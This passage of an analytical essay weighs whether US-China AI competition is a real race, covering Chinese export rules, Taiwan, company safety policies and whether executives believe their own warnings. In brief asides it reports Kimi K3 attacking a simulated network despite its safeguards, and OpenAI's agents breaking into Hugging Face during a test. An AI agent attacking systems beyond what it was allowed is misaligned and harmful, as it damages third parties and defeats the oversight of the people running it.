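The American rule of January 2025 on exporting weights also used 10²⁶. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that figure, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The parameter threshold therefore matters more for now, and Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models exceed it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the Chinese rule as covering large models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or stability. The rule will cover fewer models if they have to meet both the size and data conditions.

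China has not given up on open weights. Anything already public would stay outside the proposed rules, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let a company go ahead once it had registered the export, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. China would restrict exports of weights but leave remote use mostly unrestricted, whereas the American order of June 2026 barred foreigners from using models whose weights they had never held.

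On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new list as a proposal. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, so Beijing can see what is leaving the country and could later refuse or delay a licence for a particular model. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. If they do, it will be a small example of a restriction speeding up releases.

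### Retaliation or coincidence

Some evidence supports reading all this as retaliation for Mythos and the June order. The officials named Mythos as a concern, and the talks took place around the time of the order.

Other parts of the policy came too early to be responses to the American order of 12 June, though they could be responses to the longer American campaign over chips. In April, Chinese planners ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta had agreed the deal in December 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos. China's new rules on overseas investment deals came out in early June.

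Of the 40 technologies in the October draft, 17 concern solar power and biomedicine. The Straits Times quotes a consultant who thinks Beijing is targeting industries in which China has a growing advantage. China has added technologies to this list regularly since 2001, including algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. So China sometimes uses the list to respond to American pressure and sometimes to protect what it has become good at. It would probably have restricted its best models at some point even if Anthropic had given Mythos to everyone, though perhaps later and with less attention to hacking.

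Restricting exports is also different from racing, because needing a licence to publish one model doesn't make a Chinese company train the next one faster. Better evidence of a race would be a state project that pooled the country's chips, or a decision to drop safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* found no sign by May 2026 that Beijing was centralising computing power. China's main AI plan, AI+, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In the five-year plan published in March, China promises only to "explore development paths" towards AGI.

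Chinese safety policy has not obviously weakened under pressure either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the government had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, after the first big American chip controls. They also reported that the Communist Party's leaders called for a system of AI safety oversight in 2024, and that Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes in February 2025. In October 2026 the commerce ministry said its draft export rules were meant partly to keep AI under human control. The rules would ban outright the export of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

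These plans and institutions don't show how Chinese developers behave. Kimi K3's safeguards, for example, didn't stop it from attacking a simulated network. Still, a government that had decided to win regardless of the consequences would have little reason to write such a ban. American restrictions have more clearly damaged contact between the two countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that cooperation became harder after the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and that the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese bodies.

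### Allies and national AI

The June order gave America's allies a reason to want AI that Washington couldn't switch off, and some of their politicians said so at once. European governments had already wanted home-grown AI for years, and the order strengthened that ambition. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group expects middle powers and technology companies to build AI outside the American-Chinese rivalry and to risk getting caught in it.

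More national projects would not necessarily make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, a French or Korean AI system a year behind the frontier puts no pressure on the leader, because the leader responds only to the competitor in second place. A national system that almost matched the best American ones would add pressure, but few allies have the chips to build one.

The greater harm to the United States may be weaker enforcement of its chip controls, which depend on help from countries such as the Netherlands and Malaysia. Their governments accept lost sales partly because they expect to share in the benefits of the American lead. If they can lose access to American models overnight, they have less reason to help, and the lead shrinks. An 18-day interruption probably didn't change many minds, but a longer one might.

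### The danger to Taiwan

Ben Thompson's warning that China might bomb TSMC's factories in Taiwan is the most extreme version of the argument that a lead can provoke a rival. As the controls tighten, China gets fewer of the chips made there, so it has less to lose by destroying the factories.

Bombing the factories would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running. Because the United States already has far more AI computing power than China, an attack would be of little use to a government that expected the decisive moment within a year. It would make more sense for one that expected the contest to last five or ten years, because the American advantage in new chips is even larger than the advantage in existing ones. This is a problem for people who defend controls by saying that the lead will keep growing, since a growing lead makes an attack more worthwhile.

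China would still have strong reasons not to attack. Its own electronics industry relies on many kinds of Taiwanese chips, and an attack could start a war with a nuclear power. Beijing's policy on Taiwan also depends on much besides AI. Rhodium Group similarly expects a "cornered China" to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest makes conflict more likely. All three arguments concern incentives, and none offers evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

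If tighter controls raised the chance of war over Taiwan by even one percentage point, many people would think a few extra months of lead weren't worth it. Thompson proposes reducing that risk by letting Chinese companies buy some chips from Taiwan, but China would use some of them to train better models. Anyone choosing between the two policies needs an estimate of how much the controls change the chance of war, and nobody has a good one.

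### How talk of a race works in Washington

People can also rush because they wrongly believe the other side is racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published in 2018, treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could lead developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story is mostly wrong about China. He and Loke wrote in 2025 that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close. According to the article in Transformer, which draws on a later paper he co-wrote, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

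The 2025 evidence is slightly dated. Kimi K3 came out the following year, and in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Chinese companies are clearly trying to catch up, but companies do that in any commercial race, with or without a national project. A secret project is possible, though it would need many chips in a country that is short of them. States can misjudge whether a rival is racing, as the Allies did when they spent more than two years competing with a German bomb programme that the German army had already given up.

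American companies have invoked competition with China to seek government money and oppose regulation. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that strict rules on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

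It is hard to show that talk of a race with China changed anything. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The state passed a lighter safety law a year later, although people could have made the argument about China just as easily then. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. His adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. But Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the order, so R1 can't have caused the decision, though it gave him a better reason for it.

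The Biden administration also used this story to justify keeping chips from China, while Nvidia and Sacks used it to justify selling them, on the theory that America wins if the world runs on American technology. If a belief in the race can lead to either conclusion, something else must largely determine which one people reach, and commercial interest is an obvious candidate. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, which also paid for some of the research behind the Biden-era controls, has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises that whole circle, so the connection doesn't seem to have softened it much.

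At least one account describes talk of an AI race doing harm in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark at a conference is weak evidence, but the effect it describes is plausible, and American officials could easily avoid such language.

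### "If we stop, others will not"

AI companies can make a similar argument about their rivals. A company that pauses gives up money and influence, and its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. This argument is reasonable for a company in fourth place, because nobody else would slow down if it stopped, but it is weaker for the leader. If a company with a six-month lead pauses, nobody reaches the next level until a rival has made up those six months. The delay may be longer if rivals have been learning from the leader's releases or distilling its models. But a company with a two-week lead can delay the frontier by only about two weeks, so in a close race even the leader can honestly say that stopping would achieve little.

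Companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and then announce what it was doing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

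This is better evidence of cause than anything about China's export list, because the companies themselves gave competition as the reason. It isn't conclusive, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting to wanting revenue, and a company under no competitive pressure might also have found its old promises inconvenient. But the pressure is real, and OpenAI said that it had lost ground because of its September pause.

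Anthropic's February policy also gives some direct support to the idea that a lead allows caution. It commits the company to delaying development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A bigger lead would make that commitment more likely to apply. But Anthropic's competitors in the race include OpenAI and Google, so keeping chips and models from China would not be enough to put it in the lead.

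## Whether developers believe they are building such a weapon

Under its February policy, Anthropic will delay development only if its leaders believe the danger is serious, and many people doubt that AI executives believe their own warnings. If the executives privately regard their models as ordinary software, there is no reason to expect them to use a lead to proceed more cautiously. Their testimony about the need to keep AI from China would also be much less credible.

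### Three explanations for the warnings

The simplest explanation is that the executives mean what they say. A more cynical one is that they say it for commercial advantage, because a model that frightens generals sounds worth buying and rules for dangerous products tend to favour companies that can afford to comply. Or they may sincerely believe in the danger but let their interests shape the belief, since a person who could get very rich by building AI will find it easy to conclude that the world is safest if he builds it.

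| Explanation | What executives say in private | What they give up | What they do when safety costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The same fears, perhaps more bluntly | Money they can't expect to get back | Choose safety at least some of the time |
| Calculation | No fear, or talk of fear as a tactic | Only what brings in more later | Choose money |
| Belief shaped by interest | Real fear mixed with talk of money and rivals | Modest sums, often with some benefit in return | Find a reason why the profitable choice is also the safe one |

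The idea that developers' beliefs are shaped by their interests is the hardest of these to refute, because it is consistent with both self-sacrificing and greedy behavior. But an email in which executives agreed to invent the danger would count against it, as would a company giving up most of its revenue for safety and getting nothing back.

### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued over its change from a charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, so the verdict didn't address whether the founders believed in those dangers. The founders' emails are much better evidence of their beliefs, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from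 Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them.

In May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI was announced, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

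That email is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Musk was already worried about AI and Altman wanted his support, so a frightening email was also a good way to win it. A message from September 2017 is better evidence because sending it put Musk's funding at risk. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, told Musk that his terms for a new company could let him become a dictator through AGI. They said they also feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could become one. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

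In the same message, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They also said they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so seemed "so hubristic". In private notes from that month, which the judge later quoted, Brockman wrote more bluntly, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would wreck both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He seems to have worried about both who would control AGI and his own fortune.

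The emails are also evidence against the old suspicion that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as a publicity stunt. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous used it to build an unsafe system. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The plan to withhold therefore came three years before the model, and any marketing motive in the email was for openness. When *Wired* asked two months later whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman's draft answer mentioned danger as a reason to share less in future but didn't mention recruitment as a reason to share now.

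In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put real effort into controlling AI, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

In July 2017, Musk forwarded a news report about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project", with no date for the last step. But Musk and Brockman had discussed dropping the nonprofit structure eight days earlier, when OpenAI already needed far more money for computing power, so China was an extra reason to do what they were already inclined to do. The government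 project is harder to explain as self-interest, since few founders want the state to take over their company, although Brockman may only have meant public funding.

Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish emails selectively. Musk had a strong incentive to embarrass his former partners, but the embarrassing material that came out was about money, control and honesty. None of the published emails shows the founders agreeing to fake a fear of AI. This is only moderate evidence that their fear was sincere, because Musk warns about AI himself and would have gained little by showing that the danger was invented.

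Sutskever came closest to the idea of AI as a weapon in 2023, when he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. Fortune (2025) takes the story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which relies on people who were present. He was talking to his own scientists rather than customers or regulators. None of this shows what Anthropic's leaders say in private, because they founded their company in 2021, after most of these emails.

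### What the companies gave up

When Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the loss would be about 4 to 7 per cent of that revenue.

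That is a real cost, and no law required Anthropic to bear it. But outsiders can't check the figure, and the rule also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to distil Claude and by giving the company a favorable example to cite to officials in Washington.

Anthropic gave up its Pentagon work in early 2026 rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that cared only about money would probably have given in, especially once the government threatened to label it a supply-chain risk. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice business for its principles, but weak evidence that it thinks Claude is a world-changing weapon, because a maker of ordinary security cameras could refuse to help with mass surveillance for the same reasons.

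Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. Anthropic lost sales to GPT-5.5 in the meantime but gained enormous publicity. Either a sincere company or a cynical one could have made that choice, so it is weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

Its spending on safety is less impressive. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power to safety in a sample week in July. That seems low for a company whose researchers talk about human extinction. One week may not be typical, and safety research may depend more on people than on chips, but the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale didn't give the company's total spending on safety research.

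In September Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. He had asked companies to slow down together, so the release didn't break a promise. According to Anthropic's prospectus, new models drive revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Zvi concludes from the version filed publicly in October that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators without waiting for others, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Waiting for competitors is sensible if slowing down alone would achieve nothing, but it is also very profitable, as we should expect if interest shapes belief.

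OpenAI paused that month and says it lost ground as a result, which is evidence on the other side. But the pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company worried only about its reputation might also have paused then.

### The staff who spoke out

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. He had spent three years at the two companies combined, though the headline suggests he spent them all at Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

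Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he posted. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard them express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their fears in public, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they would exaggerate them. Nobody can check those conversations, though he was in a position to hear them.

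He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but kept racing because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere. He thought no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a slowdown by everyone.

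Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Other well-known figures give similar numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, and up to 20 per cent from Musk. Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. None of these figures comes from measurement, and Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

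Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares when Hubinger's post appeared, so many people took it for a blunder or for fear marketing. Marketing seems unlikely, because a company would have to be very reckless to plan such a backlash just before a share sale. By the next afternoon, one senator had accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and a congressman was again calling for an AI kill switch. Even Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China, said guardrails were needed. Axios described the AI laboratories as being in "full panic" about public opinion.

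Still, Coxon and the two current employees who publicly agreed with him are three people from a company of about 5,300. Researchers who fear AI may be more likely to join Anthropic, and those who find the fear silly have less reason to post about it. The July letter on pacing AI had far more signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, but someone can want the option of slowing down without expecting extinction.

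### The case that fear is marketing

Sam Altman has accused Anthropic of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos. He said such marketing was probably the most effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI, though he allowed that some of the safety concerns were real. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his comparison with someone who has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. In fact, $100 million was the value of the free use Anthropic offered its partners, not a price it charged them, although companies often offer free use to win customers.

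Altman isn't well placed to complain. In 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has since compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts. By September 2026 OpenAI was restricting the full hacking abilities of its own model, Astra.

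A different version of the charge concerns lobbying. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by calling for more research into the harms of tobacco. He argues that AI companies instead point to a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can handle what they have made.

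His evidence is mostly about timing. Neither a US government document from 2016 nor a European Commission one from 2021 listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He doubts that executives planned this in secret, and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

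The timing fits the theory, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have changed what officials worried about regardless of what executives said. Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress also fits the theory poorly. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an If Anyone Builds It page whose writers also wrote a book against building superintelligence, criticizes him for not mentioning extinction. He listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other present-day problems, several of them close to those Kayser-Bril says the industry wants to hide. And the investors who campaigned against California's SB 1047 warned about China.

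Kayser-Bril's argument is stronger in Musk's case. In March 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, in case humanity lost control of its civilisation. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started his own AI company, xAI, in the same month. He may have believed everything in the letter, but he didn't delay starting the company because of it.

Raising money is another possible motive. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its prospectus, filed publicly in October, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed 38 pages of risks.

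A long list of risks is partly legal protection. Companies must tell investors what could go wrong, and a shareholder who has read about rogue AI can't easily claim later that nobody mentioned it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share sales who says that long lists are common. If Anthropic thought fear attracted investors, though, we would expect it to emphasize the worst danger more. Zvi finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down, and that Anthropic tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The founders come closest to using danger as a selling point in their letter to shareholders, where they write that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good".

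Few industries tell customers that their product might kill everyone. Kayser-Bril observes that even nuclear power companies always played down the risk of catastrophe. He sees this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it also suggests that such warnings are usually bad for business. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg took the more usual approach and called fears about AI "farfetched". A company that markets itself as careful may still profit from fear, even if Zuckerberg's doesn't.

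The fear is also older than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they didn't invent it, though they could still make use of it. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* says its writers told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that such concerns go back decades and that calling them a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He accepted that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

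Incumbents would benefit from some of the policies they recommend. Chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a company with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments can pay for safety audits more easily than a start-up can. But aircraft safety rules also favour Boeing, and they still prevent crashes.

### "Better us than them"

Coxon wrote that people often ask why developers keep building AI if they truly believe it is dangerous. The Manhattan Project shows that people can build something they believe is dangerous. Many of its physicists built a weapon they feared because they feared a German one more.

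AI developers make much the same argument, that if someone is going to build the dangerous system anyway, it is better for careful people to do it. Altman's 2015 email about Google is an early example, and Coxon attributes the same reasoning to his colleagues at Anthropic.

We can work out when this argument succeeds. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if a company stays out of the race. If it joins, let *p* be the chance that it wins and *a* the chance of catastrophe if it does. Its arrival also makes everyone else hurry, which adds *d* to the danger if somebody else wins. Joining makes the world safer only if

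*pa* + (1 − *p*)(*r* + *d*) < *r*,

which means that

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d* − *a*).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the company stays out, 10 per cent if it joins and wins, and 25 per cent if it joins and loses, because its arrival makes the others more dangerous. The company should then join only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If its own AI would be only slightly safer than the others', with an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, it needs more than a 71 per cent chance of winning. If its AI would be no safer, joining can't reduce the risk.

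A careful company might instead persuade the others to copy its safety standards. In that case *d* would be negative, and joining could be worthwhile even if the company never won. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably hope for this, but the companies' record since 2015 suggests that newcomers also speed up the race.

Altman co-founded OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the more responsible company. Musk left OpenAI's board and later started xAI. Each new company could say it would be safer than the last, but together they turned a field that Altman feared Google would dominate into a race among several companies. At most one can be the most careful, and their founders have a strong financial reason to overestimate how careful they are.

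The argument also assumes that nobody can stop the race. Altman was nearly certain of this in 2015. Krueger thinks that executives are frightened and would like someone to defuse the race, but wrongly believe it can't be done. He would do it by cutting off the supply of chips in every country. Coxon thinks that the attack on Hugging Face has made agreements between American companies more likely. People will put less effort into stopping the race the more often the leading companies call it inevitable.

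Developers who believe the arms-race argument also have a reason to sell products. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best results every year, more than eight times as many chips as soon as possible, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". This would take a lot of capital, and selling a product is an obvious way to raise it. But if safety always requires another round of sales, a company can't use the argument to decide when to stop.

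Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build it. Hubinger says that superintelligence arising from this kind of self-improvement is what worries him. A sincere person could still work on it if they thought a less careful company would otherwise build it first. But they should be able to say what evidence would make them stop, and the need to keep up with competitors gives them a reason to keep demanding stronger evidence.

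Rival governments can use the argument as well, and when both do, they are back in the security dilemma.

### Present models and future ones

Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low. This removes much of the apparent inconsistency in selling Claude, because a company can sell a fairly safe product while fearing its successors. But it can't separate the two completely, since revenue from present models pays for the development of later ones.

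Executives who describe AI as a weapon that could change the world mostly mean future systems. Their claims about present models are narrower and mainly concern hacking. Ben Thompson's argument that no state will leave such power in private hands depends on forecasts about those future systems, but Howard Lutnick's order in June 2026 applied to a model already on sale. Officials who hear "country of geniuses" and "thousands of software flaws" in the same week may not notice that the first is a prediction and the second is a test result.

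Independent tests can show whether a model is as good at hacking as its maker claims, but not why the maker claims it. A company can describe a dangerous model truthfully just to attract customers, or sincerely believe a warning that turns out to be wrong. As Axios notes, companies also work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so a warning that sounds exaggerated may describe something nobody else has tested yet.

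Sutskever's forecasts from 2017 show how wrong a sincere insider can be. He wrote that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. He also promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs that trick an AI system into making mistakes, by the end of August. Neither happened. He was asking for money at the time, but someone trying to deceive a backer would be very unlikely to choose a claim the backer could check in seven weeks. He was much more accurate about the importance of computing power and the arrival of convincing chatbots.

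The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks today's companies are making a similar mistake. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that the companies avoid this problem by assuming AI will solve it for them. He is too confident about that, because AI already helps build its successors and its abilities are growing quickly. But he has come to believe that the companies are sincere, and this doesn't comfort him, because he thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

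He blames this attitude for the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted an impressive score before its own share sale. If he is right about the main cause, a more cynical company might have run the test more carefully, if only because a break-in would hurt its business.
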